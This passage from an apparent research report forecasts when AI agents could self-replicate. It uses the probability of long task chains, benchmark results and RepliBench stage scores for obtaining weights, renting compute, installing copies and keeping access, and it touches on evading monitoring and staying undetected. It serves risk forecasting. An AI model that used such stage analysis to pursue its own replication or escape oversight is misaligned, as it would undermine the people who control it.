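The pace is much less certain than the direction. Fitted trends can change quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber task length from 8 months to 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. To better estimate the pace for replication, AISI would need to run the same tasks on each new generation of models at several budgets, in both a standard scaffold and the best one available, and report refusals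 separately.

Even a perfectly measured curve would predict only when models will reach a given score. In the log-odds example, a threshold of 95% gives a date around the end of 2026, and 99% gives one about a year later. RepliBench provides no basis for treating either score as the point at which replication becomes possible.

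## Compounding error: the arithmetic of long task chains

Premise 2 requires a rule for combining the stages' success rates into a success rate for the whole process. Multiplying them is rarely exactly right, but it is a useful starting point because most of its errors are easiest to explain by showing how to correct the product.

### The independence baseline

Take a process with $n$ stages, all of them necessary, and let each succeed with probability $p$. Suppose also that the stages are independent, meaning that the result at one doesn't change the chances at any other. A fraction $p$ of runs pass the first stage, a fraction $p$ of those pass the second, and so on down the chain, so the whole process succeeds with probability

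$$P=p^n$$

If the stages have different rates, $P$ is the product of those rates. This is the independence baseline, and the fall in $P$ as the chain gets longer is called compounding error. The last column below shows the rate every stage needs for the whole chain to succeed half the time.

| Stages | 90% per stage | 95% per stage | 99% per stage | Rate needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
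| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% | 99.3% |

For even odds of completing a chain of $n$ stages, each stage can fail about $0.69/n$ of the time, so a chain twice as long needs half the failure rate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making business agents more reliable, uses the same arithmetic to argue that 99% accuracy per step isn't nearly enough for long workflows. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that a chain of 99% steps drops below even odds at step 69. They treat the formula as only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and errors depend on one another.

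Under this baseline, steady progress on the stages can also look like a sudden jump in whole-chain success, because the slope of $p^n$, $np^{n-1}$, increases with $p$. With ten stages, one extra percentage point per stage adds about 0.02 points to whole-chain success when $p$ is 50%, and about 4 points when $p$ is 90%.

If each of ten stages follows the log-odds curve from the previous section, scoring 60%, 89% and 98% in successive years, whole-chain success rises from 0.6% to 31% to 79%. An evaluator who ran the full process ten times a year would most likely see no successes in the first year, about three in the second and about eight in the third, although no stage had improved suddenly. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) gives this compounding as one reason why abilities can seem to emerge suddenly.

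### The exact rule

There is a version of the product that needs no assumption of independence. Write $S_i$ for success at stage $i$. Then

$$P(S_1,\dots,S_n)=P(S_1)\,P(S_2\mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n\mid S_1,\dots,S_{n-1})$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it always holds. Each factor is a stage's success rate among runs that have passed every earlier stage, in whatever condition those stages left them.

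The mistake is to fill in the formula with rates measured separately, each from a clean start. A subtask on installing a model might give the agent a suitable server, a short instruction and an empty history. In a full run, the agent reaches that stage with a server it chose itself, which may be too small, and a long record of earlier work to keep track of.

Suppose two stages each have a 90% pass rate from a clean start. In a fifth of the runs that pass the first stage, the agent has rented a server with too little memory, and nobody checks for this. In those runs, the second stage succeeds only 40% of the time. The second stage's overall pass rate in the chain is then $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.80$, so the whole process succeeds 72% of the time, instead of the 81% predicted by multiplying the two clean-start rates. Multiplying can also underestimate success, because an agent that has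 just rented a server has learned how the provider's interface works and may do better at the next stage than an agent that starts there.

Google DeepMind introduced a method of this kind in 2024 for tasks that models almost never complete. Evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, the starting point can be either a human-written solution or a random pick from the model's own successful attempts at the previous milestone. The second option gets much closer to the conditional rate because the agent starts with the kind of mess its own work would have left. Tests from prepared starting points can't check whether their success rates limit the rates in deployment, a belief that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026)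 calls the "transport assumption".

The product is also wrong if a stage isn't necessary. Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with full runs on ten tasks. When they counted a run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates matched the full runs on nine tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were clearly too low on seven, because agents could also succeed by routes the milestones left out. This matters for replication because an agent needs only one way to get a server. If it can try two independent ways that each work 60% of the time, it gets a server 84% of the time.

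### Bounds without independence

What can a forecaster conclude from the stage rates alone, knowing nothing about how the stages depend on each other? Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, apply a classical result, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-(n-1)\right)\ \le\ P\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

The upper bound on the chain's success rate is the success rate of its weakest stage, since the chain can't succeed more often than any one of its stages. The lower bound comes from subtracting the sum of the stages' failure rates from 100%, assuming no two stages fail in the same run.

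In a chain of four stages with success rates of 95%, 90%, 90% and 60%, the baseline, which assumes independence, is $0.95\times0.9\times0.9\times0.6\approx46\%$. If failures never overlap, $5\%+10\%+10\%+40\%=65\%$ of runs fail and 35% succeed. If the three stronger stages fail only in runs where the weakest stage also fails, 60% succeed. Whole-chain success therefore lies between 35% and 60%, and the range can't be narrowed without more information, because both extremes are possible.

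For longer chains, the lower bound is usually useless. It is zero whenever the average success rate per stage is at most $1-1/n$, which is 75% for four stages and 90% for ten. If ten stages each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain could succeed anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time.

The bounds hold for any dependence between stages, but only if each stage's success rate stays the same within the chain. In the example of the undersized server, the formula gives two stages at 90% a joint success rate of at least 80%, but the chain succeeded only 72% of the time because the second stage's rate fell below 90% once the agent had to work on the server it had rented. A forecaster who puts clean-start scores into these bounds can therefore get a lower bound that is too high.

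### Do correlated errors hurt?

If two stages each succeed 90% of the time and are independent, both succeed in 81% of runs. If they always succeed or fail together, perhaps because both depend on whether the agent has understood the same manual, both succeed in 90% of runs. Each stage fails equally often in either case, but when the failures occur in the same runs, fewer runs fail.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show that, for two stages, the difference between true success and the baseline exactly equals the covariance of the two results, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. Here the covariance is $0.90-0.81=0.09$. Whole-chain success is higher than the baseline when the covariance is positive and lower when it is negative.

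Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, claim the opposite. Their paper studies how the reliability of agents declines on longer tasks, and argues that positively correlated errors push success below the baseline. With $T$ steps, a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ at each and a covariance of $\rho\varepsilon^2$ between any two failures, they derive

$$P(\text{all succeed})\le\exp\left(-\varepsilon T-\frac{\rho\varepsilon^2T(T-1)}{2}\right)$$

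The two matching stages are a counterexample. With $T=2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a covariance of 0.09, the right-hand side is $e^{-0.29}$, or about 75%, but the true success rate is 90%.

The derivation is correct that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failures per run, but wrong to treat a higher variance as a lower chance of having no failures. In the example, the average is 0.2 failures per run whether or not the stages are correlated. If the stages are independent, 81% of runs have no failures, 18% have one and 1% have two. If they always succeed or fail together, 90% have none and 10% have two. Correlation increases the variance by concentrating the failures in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

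With three or more stages, positive correlation between every pair isn't enough to guarantee that the whole chain succeeds at least as often as independence predicts. Take three stages at 50%, and suppose 26% of runs pass none of them, 72% pass exactly two (each pair equally often) and 2% pass all three. Any two stages succeed together in 26% of runs, slightly more than the 25% that independence predicts, yet all three succeed in only 2%, against a baseline of 12.5%. This could happen if the agent's budget nearly always ran out before it could complete a third stage. A stronger condition, positive association, rules such cases out by requiring that any two quantities that can only go up as more stages succeed have a covariance of at least zero. As *Large deviation upper bounds for sums of positively associated indicators* (2014) notes, the independent case then always gives a bound in one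 direction. For a chain, the success rate is at least the baseline.

Positive association between stages is a natural assumption when runs differ mainly in difficulty. Suppose half the machines an agent meets are of a familiar kind, and it passes each of ten stages 99% of the time on those and 81% of the time on the rest. Its average rate per stage is 90%, which gives a baseline of 35% for the whole chain. But it completes the chain on 90% of the familiar machines and 12% of the unfamiliar ones, or 51% overall. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a model completed 72.7% of long chains against a predicted 35%. Part of that gap may have a similar cause, although more lenient grading of the chains probably also contributed.

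Dependence between stages can lower the chance of success, for example when the stages draw on the same limited resource, like the budget above. An agent that spends most of its money on a fast server is more likely to pass the installation stage but less likely to be able to pay next month's bill.

The other case is damage that carries forward, like the undersized server. This is closer to what Khanal and colleagues have in mind when they write that a confused agent tends to stay confused. But here the later stages fail more often than they did in separate tests, so the average number of failures rises. Correlation at fixed failure rates does not have this effect. (In a chain where the first error is fatal, confusion after that error makes no difference anyway.)

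Khanal and colleagues found that some models did worse on long tasks than the baseline predicted from short ones, but their data fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the long tasks were harder from the start. For the model GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent had completed any subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues read this as a sign of correlated errors, but trouble at the first subtask can't come from failing an earlier one.

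Khanal and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate alone. In a chain without retries, however, reducing the correlation while the error rate stays the same would generally make the whole chain less likely to succeed.

### Retries

So far each stage has had one attempt. If an agent can try a stage up to $k$ times, and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability

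$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Retries have a large effect on success rates. A stage with a 60% chance of success on one attempt has a 94% chance with three. In a chain of ten stages at 90% each, allowing two attempts per stage raises each stage's success rate to 99% and the whole chain's from 35% to 90%.

Correlation now lowers the agent's chance of success. If a stage fails because the agent misunderstands something, it will probably misunderstand it again. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same covariance argument to show that two positively correlated attempts both fail more often than two independent attempts would. In a related setting, where two copies of one model handled successive parts of a job, they found that both copies failed on 90% of the jobs on which at least one did. Suppose that after a first failure the second attempt fails half the time instead of 10% of the time. One retry then raises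 a stage's success rate from 90% to only 95%, and the ten-stage chain's to only 60%.

It also matters what a failure destroys. Starting the ten-stage chain again from the beginning gives two chances at 35%, or 58% overall, far below the 90% from retrying each stage separately. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out the difference for agents that rarely succeed. Let the agent make $B$ attempts at individual stages in total, with a small success rate $p$ at each of $n$ stages. Its chance of finishing is approximately

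$$Bp^n\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{(Bp)^n}{n!}$$

The first expression applies if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and the second if the agent keeps all its progress. With four stages, a 0.1% success rate at each stage and 100 attempts, the first gives a chance of about one in ten billion and the second about four in a million. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first chance but multiplies the second by 16.

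The same test results can therefore be reassuring or not, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of what it calls self-proliferation, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each attempted the four milestones of one task ten times and failed every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts in deployment would still leave less than a 1% chance of completing the task, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure wipes out the agent's progress, but only 10 if progress survives. Both figures rely on the transport assumption.

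Replication probably lies between these extremes. An agent still has its rented server after a failed installation, but if the provider closes its account, it may have to find another server and copy the weights again.

### Recovery, and errors that nobody can undo

A retry requires the agent to know that something has failed. Often an error goes unnoticed for a while, and what matters is whether the agent finds and repairs it before it ends the run. In the simplest model of recovery, each step goes wrong with probability $q$ and the agent repairs a share $s$ of its errors in time, so

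$$P=(1-q(1-s))^n$$

An agent that makes errors at a rate of 3% per step and repairs none of them completes a 100-step task about 5% of the time. Repairing five in six errors lowers the effective error rate to 0.5% and raises the success rate to about 61%.

Wang and colleagues use a slightly more detailed model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs never recover, about one in ten runs has not failed after 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten have not failed. The second result agrees well with the simpler formula, because a contaminated run recovers before it fails with probability $0.25/0.30$, or five in six. The parameters are invented, but they show why two agents that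 make equally many mistakes can have very different failure rates over a long run if one recovers more often.

Agents are less likely to notice an error when it looks like a normal result. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. An agent that accepts a corrupted disk-space figure has no reason to retry the step.

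An agent can't undo some errors even after it notices them. It can't recall a message that a hosting company has read, recover money it has sent to a fraudulent seller, or restore a file after deleting the only copy. Blind retries can also do harm. If an agent pays for a server and the confirmation gets lost, a second payment may use up the budget for the next stage. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues describe, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the real-world effect in 53% of trials.

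Unrecoverable errors limit how much retries can help. Suppose each attempt at a stage succeeds 90% of the time, fails harmlessly 8% of the time and fails irreversibly 2% of the time. With unlimited retries, the agent passes the stage with probability $0.90/(0.90+0.02)$, or about 98%. Its probability of passing ten such stages is about 80%. In a long process, the share of failures that are irreversible can therefore matter more than the pass rate measured by a subtask score.

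### Choosing the number of stages

All these formulas contain $n$, the number of steps, which depends on how the task is divided. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the baseline for "a chosen decomposition" into steps, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) likewise treats the number of steps in each subtask as a setting the designer picks.

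Dividing a process into more steps doesn't change the estimate if the success rates are adjusted to match. If a stage with a 90% success rate is split into two independent, equally difficult steps, each has a rate of about 94.9%, and the product is still 90%. The estimate goes wrong when a forecaster takes $p$ from one division of the process and $n$ from another. AISI's 60% is an average over 11 evaluations in four parts of the process. Raising it to the fourth power gives 13%, and raising it to the eleventh gives 0.4%. Neither is a sound estimate of whole-chain success, because the evaluations aren't a sequence that an agent has to complete, and it may need some of those skills many times and others not at all.

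Using an average as $p$ introduces a further error. The four stages at 95%, 90%, 90% and 60% average 84%, which gives about 49% for the chain, but the true product is 46%. Using the average never underestimates the product, and the overestimate grows as the stages differ more.

To see how much this choice affects the forecast date, suppose every stage starts at a 60% success rate in mid-2025 and follows the log-odds curve from the previous section. The table shows how long the whole chain takes to reach a 50% chance of success, with and without one independent retry at each stage.

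| Number of stages | Years to even odds, no retries | Years to even odds, one retry per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Without retries, each doubling of the number of stages delays the date by about five months. That is a milder penalty than the collapse of $p^n$ might suggest, because on this curve the failure rate of each stage eventually falls by about four fifths every year. The delay would be much longer if progress on the stages slowed down. (A forecaster can avoid counting stages by assuming a constant failure rate per hour of work, which is the idea behind time horizons.)

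Allowing one retry per stage brings the ten-stage date forward by about 11 months. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every subtask score and on how fast the scores are rising, but still predict dates nearly two years apart because one assumes ten stages with a retry at each and the other assumes 50 stages with no retries.

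## What experiments on long task chains have found

A chain of tasks can succeed more or less often than the independence baseline, and only experiments can show which happens. The 2026 experiments below tested general office, web and command-line work, not replication, but some of that work, such as repairing unfamiliar software from a command line, is close to parts of the replication process.

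### Chains that beat the baseline

*APIFlow-Bench*, published in August 2026 by a team at the software company Postman, allows an unusually direct comparison between performance on separate tasks and on chains of them. Its agents work with simulated web services. A typical task begins with a failed request, such as a nightly download that the server rejects because an access token has expired. The agent has to find out how to renew the token, repeat the request and report the value it gets. In each of 13 simulated "worlds", the team built a sequence of up to 20 such segments, which it used both as separate tasks and in chains. Nineteen models attempted every task five times with the same simple scaffold.

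GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate segments. If segments succeeded independently at that rate, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains ($0.949^{20}\approx35\%$), but it completed 72.7%, or 40 of 55 runs. Those runs come from only 11 worlds, so the 90% confidence interval is wide (45.5% to 90.9%), but it lies entirely above 35%. The other models show the same pattern. The team excluded two worlds where no model completed the full chain, then multiplied the segment pass rates for each model in each remaining world. These products averaged 41.4%, while the models completed 74.4% of the chains.

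The grading rule accounts for some of this gap. A chain counts as complete if the agent gets the last segment right and has done any earlier steps that later ones depend on. Few segments depend on each other, so an agent can often skip many of them. In successful runs on the 20-segment chains, the median number of tool calls was 14, less than one per segment. The baseline multiplies 20 success rates, even though the chain may require far fewer successes. If a chain required only six independent segments, each with a 94.9% success rate, the expected completion rate would be 73%, so lenient grading could in principle explain GPT-5.5's entire gap.

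The competing explanation is that an agent competent enough to handle the early part of a world may also be more likely to handle the later part, which is the positive association described in the previous section. The published results don't show how much each explanation contributes. Measuring that would require checking every segment as strictly inside the chain as outside it. The two excluded worlds come closest, because their graders check steps in the middle, and all 190 runs there failed. But those steps aren't in the instructions, so the agents may have failed because nobody told them what to do.

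Grading can also make a chain look harder than it is. In 169 of the 219 failures in the other nine worlds, the agent left the simulated system in the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these 169 came from two worlds. If grading had required only a correct final state, the completion rate would have been 94% instead of 74%. The 94% figure may be more relevant to replication, because a replicating agent doesn't have to give a final answer.

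### Whole tasks that fail

Agents did much worse in real business software. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 106 office jobs that usually took more than 100 steps and involved several programs. They scored each job with weighted checks on the final state and counted it as complete only if the agent passed every check. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available points on average but completed only four jobs.

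In one failed run that came close to passing, Opus 4.6 spent 210 steps processing an expense claim and earned 16 of 20 points. It failed two checks, one of them because a bill was dated 19 March instead of 20 March. The agent noticed the wrong date at step 124 and tried to correct it, but never checked that the correction had worked. It gave the date as 20 March in its closing summary, although the bill was still dated 19 March.

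Few runs came this close. The models' average scores ranged from 23% to 44% of the points, so most of the work was usually wrong or missing. Shi and colleagues say that multiplying such scores makes near-zero completion inevitable. An agent with a 44% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would complete about one job in 4,000, while Opus 4.7 completed four of 106. But this baseline is too low, because jobs with fewer checks were also easier. Jobs with at most six checks had an average score of about 65%, and the chance of passing six independent checks at that rate is $0.65^6$, or 7.5%. SaaS-Bench shows how low whole-task success can be when the parts are unreliable, but it doesn't show that agents do worse than the baseline.

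*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined existing desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, into 347 chains of two to four tasks. The agent received either all the tasks in one instruction or one task at a time. The prediction in the table below is each model's average task success rate raised to the power of the chain length, then averaged over the chains.

| Model | Instructions | Tasks completed | Chains predicted | Chains completed |
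|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 63% | 26% | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | All at once | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| Opus 4.7 | One at a time | 50% | 14% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | All at once | 23% | 2% | 5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | One at a time | 41% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One at a time | 23% | 2% | 2% |

The models completed about as many chains as predicted from their success rates on individual tasks, or somewhat more. But those rates were measured within the chains, so the table can't show whether the same tasks would have been easier on their own.

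When the agents got all the tasks at once, all three models completed a smaller share of four-task chains than two-task chains, though the decline was not always steady. Opus 4.7 fell from 17% to 5% and Kimi 2.5 from 13% to zero, while GPT-5.5 completed 24% at two tasks, 4% at three and 13% at four. Each model attempted each chain only once, and chains of different lengths contain different tasks. Siu and colleagues warn against treating length as a scale of difficulty. In a sample of 320 failures, 60% were near misses in which the agent produced the right kind of file with a wrong value or format.

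Some evidence points the other way. Khanal and colleagues found that Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 33.0%, though the long tasks may have been harder. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, as would be expected if success at one stage were positively associated with success at others.

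### What happens after an error

How far a run goes wrong depends partly on whether one mistake makes the next more likely. Lee (2026) studied this in *Capable but Unreliable*, using records of 22 models attempting the 108 practical tasks in the Toolathlon benchmark three times each. For every task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, and counted a call to any other tool as a deviation. After a deviation, the chance that the next call was also a deviation was 22.7 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 18.1%.

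This effect implies fairly short detours. If only the previous call matters, the chance of continuing a detour is about 41%, and the average detour lasts $1/(1-0.41)\approx1.7$ calls, compared with about 1.2 without the effect. The effect was only slightly stronger in runs that eventually failed (24.7 points) than in runs that succeeded (20.7), so successful agents also made detours and often recovered from them.

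The case for a causal effect rests on 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Within a pair, neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference in outcome. Lee found that the successful runs stuck more closely to the usual tools. However, this natural experiment compares successful and failed runs, while the 22.7 points come from a separate regression on consecutive calls. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since an agent already in trouble may turn to unusual tools to get out of it. The difference between successful and failed runs became detectable only about three quarters of the way through, which fits that explanation and Lee's account of gradual drift equally well. Lee estimates that restarting the runs that had strayed furthest by then would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but has not tested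 this.

Wang and colleagues, whose November 2026 study cites the 22.7-point figure, regard an experiment by Sinha and colleagues as closer to an intervention. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and plans they needed, then inserted wrong earlier outputs into the record. Later accuracy fell. Because the researchers chose where the errors went, harder tasks can't explain the result. Most of the other evidence in Wang and colleagues' study is observational. For example, GPT-4's edits in a coding scaffold eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that difference may arise because difficult edits are more likely to fail.

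A language model annotated 95 failed runs from the study's own data, nearly all by teams of agents answering research questions. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs, information in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that information in only seven. Agents retried, replanned or otherwise responded to trouble in 34 runs. Four of those responses removed part of the problem and none removed all of it. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but still relied on the false belief that had caused the trouble, so the same loop came back in another form.

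Going back to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, according to the annotations. In most of the others, the flaw was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have followed it again. Because the sample contains only failed runs and leaves out those that agents rescued, the study can't provide the recovery rate that the formulas in the previous section require.

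Agents may also become less accurate as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Later steps may be harder, which could explain the drop.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened web, operating-system, database and simulated-robot tasks by adding subtasks. The performance of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks. If the success rate per subtask were constant, overall success would follow $p^n$, which falls fastest at the beginning. So either the added subtasks were harder or the agents became worse at handling them. The team's failure analysis supports the second explanation to some extent.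 Bad plans accounted for a substantial share of failures, as did running out of memory and ignoring earlier instructions.

### Which conditions replication resembles

The benchmarks differ in how easily an agent can detect its mistakes. APIFlow-Bench is designed without hidden requirements, so an agent can always learn what is wrong from the documentation or an error message. The business software in SaaS-Bench does not always report mistakes. In another SaaS-Bench job, Opus 4.6 had to record a company as a customer but filled in the form in a way that created a person instead, and no error appeared. The agent attached invoices and a payment to the wrong record, and 52 steps later it took a balance report showing both names as confirmation that its work was correct. The mistake lost the agent 10 of the job's 33 points.

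They also differ in the consequences of retrying. An agent can repeat a request to a simulated server as often as its budget allows, but APIFlow-Bench points out that agents connected to real services can't retry without penalty.

Installing a copy resembles the favourable conditions in several ways. The copy has to run, but the agent can take any route to get there, and a wrong date in a log doesn't matter. A model server that won't start usually produces an error message, and a failed installation can normally be repeated. The agents in the Fudan experiment got past many such obstacles.

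The closest general test of such tasks is *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of times the agent must read some output before it can decide what to do next. A task with a hundred operations may have a depth of one if a single script can perform them all. Its audit of six existing sets of command-line tasks found that 94% of the solved tasks in the automatically generated sets needed no more than three turns. Installing software on an unfamiliar machine tends to be deep, because the agent must see an error before it can decide how to fix it.

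Huang and colleagues then built 105 deep tasks in real software. In every segment, the usual method fails at some step, and the agent must deal with that failure to get a result the next segment needs. The final checks cover the earlier segments again. None of six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed half the tasks. After passing all the earlier segments, one model passed the next segment 88% of the time and another 74%. Over six segments, these rates multiply to overall success rates of about 47% and 16%.

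Obtaining and keeping machines is more like the SaaS-Bench jobs. An agent that enters the wrong billing details may not notice until a payment fails, and more of its errors are irreversible. The agent would also face people trying to stop it, which none of these benchmarks include. Multiplying clean-start scores is therefore more likely to underestimate an agent's chances on the installation steps than on the steps that involve money, accounts and staying undetected.

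### Do stronger models close the gap?

As models improve, the gap between their success rates on one segment and on the whole chain eventually shrinks, even if they get no better at chaining segments. Under the independence baseline, this gap is $p-p^n$. For six segments, it widens until $p$ reaches about 70% and then shrinks. For 20 segments, it starts to shrink at about 85%. Both models tested by Huang and colleagues are past that point, and the gap is 58 points for the weaker model and 41 for the stronger one. A shrinking gap therefore does not prove that newer models recover better. To show that, they would have to beat the baseline by more than their predecessors did.

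Comparisons between successive models are inconclusive. On SaaS-Bench, Opus 4.6 completed two jobs and Opus 4.7 completed four, but GPT-5.4 completed four and GPT-5.5 only two. Every model that Shi and colleagues compared passed fewer of the late checks than of the early ones, and the relative drop was similar for strong and weak models. On the 20-segment chains of APIFlow-Bench, scores fell from 61.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 60.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but rose from 56.4% for Kimi K2.5 to 58.2% for Kimi K2.6. The confidence intervals are tens of points wide, and a model could score above 82% only by completing a chain that every other model failed.

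There is better evidence that strong models are more consistent. Across APIFlow-Bench, the models' scores were within seven points of each other when one success in five attempts was enough, but 44 points apart when all five had to succeed. GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower when all five attempts had to succeed than it did on a single attempt, while the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower. Similarly, the three strongest models tested by Khanal and colleagues still completed at least 79% of the longest tasks. Greater consistency at each stage makes a model more likely to complete any chain, even if it is no better at recovering from errors.

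*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* is more pessimistic, arguing that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix these failures and that agents need better planning and memory. The failure analysis supports work on planning and memory, but the experiment can't show that stronger models won't improve at both. It tested two models from 2025, and in three of the four areas their scores converged on long tasks mainly because both were close to zero. Measuring the effect of model strength would require giving several generations of models the same chains and scoring every segment both separately and within the chain, which none of these experiments did.

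## Uneven progress and the weakest stage

Premise 3 requires that the test covers every necessary stage and that none lags far behind the others. The most useful public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which divides replication into four domains and tested the five strongest models of the third quarter of 2025 in each. The table gives the best score in each domain. The example tasks come from *RepliBench*, the April 2025 article that introduced AISI's benchmark.

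| Domain | Example task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copying a model's weights off a protected server | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | Opening an account with a cloud provider | 84% |
| Installing a copy | Setting up copies that can set up further copies | 46% |
| Keeping access | Building a system to control a network of machines | 70% |

AISI concludes that the models are best at the early stages and struggle at the later ones. The score for installing a copy fits this. The score for keeping access fits less well, since it is only ten points below the score for obtaining weights, though the other four models may have done much worse. The four best scores may also come from different models, so their product, 22%, may not describe any single model.

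Even the ranking of the domains is uncertain, because the 11 evaluations average fewer than three per domain. If task success rates have a standard deviation of 35 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error is about 20 points for a domain with three evaluations and about 29 for the difference between two such domains. The gap between installing a copy and keeping access is 24 points, so a different choice of tasks could have reversed their order. AISI had found the same broad pattern in its April tests, but probably with many of the same tasks.

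Obtaining computing power, the domain with the highest score (84%), may also contain the hardest step. In the April tests, models were good at using cloud providers' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at an identity check of the kind that banks require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still lists identity checks for cloud access among the key steps that models can't reliably complete. The high score is compatible with this if the identity check is only one of several evaluations in the domain, or one of the nine that AISI left out of the trend. Like the overall score, a domain score is an average and can hide a weak step.

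### How an average misleads

A model that passes four stages at rates of 90%, 85%, 40% and 30% has an average score of 61%. The product of those rates, which is the independence baseline for completing the whole chain, is 9%. One possible successor passes the two strong stages every time but is no better at the weak ones. Another improves only at the weak stages, to 52.5% and 42.5%. Both successors average 67.5%, but the baseline is 12% for the first and 17% for the second.

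The first successor also has less room to improve, because it can gain nothing more from the strong stages and its weakest stage caps the whole chain at 30%, compared with 42.5% for the other successor. A small gain at one stage raises the product in inverse proportion to that stage's success rate. At the starting success rates, an extra percentage point on the 30% stage raises the product three times as much as one on the 90% stage, but both raise the average by the same amount.

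In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiply the three scores because a model that lacks any one of them should pose little danger. Across the 13 models, the product had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of 400 simulated cases in which the model did something dangerous without the monitor noticing. This supports using the product to rank models, but not reading it as a probability, because no model's product was above 0.17 and yet one model did something dangerous unnoticed in 32% of cases.

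However, the team averages within each of the three scores. The capability score combines autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, has hazardous knowledge comparable to that of larger models but can't carry out long tasks by itself. That knowledge raises its average even though the model couldn't act on it alone.

### Forecasting stage by stage

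A better forecast fits a separate curve to each stage, then combines the stages. Suppose the four stages start where they did above, three follow the earlier log-odds curve, gaining 1.67 a year, and the weakest improves at half that rate.

| Years from now | Average | Weakest stage | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 81% | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 91% | 69% | 65% |
| 3 | 96% | 84% | 83% |
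| 4 | 98% | 92% | 92% |

As the other stages approach 100%, the whole chain's success rate approaches that of the weakest stage. A forecaster interested in high reliability can therefore approximate when the chain will reach it by estimating when the weakest stage will. Here the average across stages reaches 95% after about 2.8 years, while the weakest stage takes about 4.5 years.

The slowest stage may also have the least data. If its estimated success rate is 30%, based on three evaluations with a standard error of 20 points, the true rate could easily be 10% or 50%. At the same pace of improvement, the stage would then reach 95% in 6.2 or 3.5 years, respectively. Uncertainty about the pace widens the range further.

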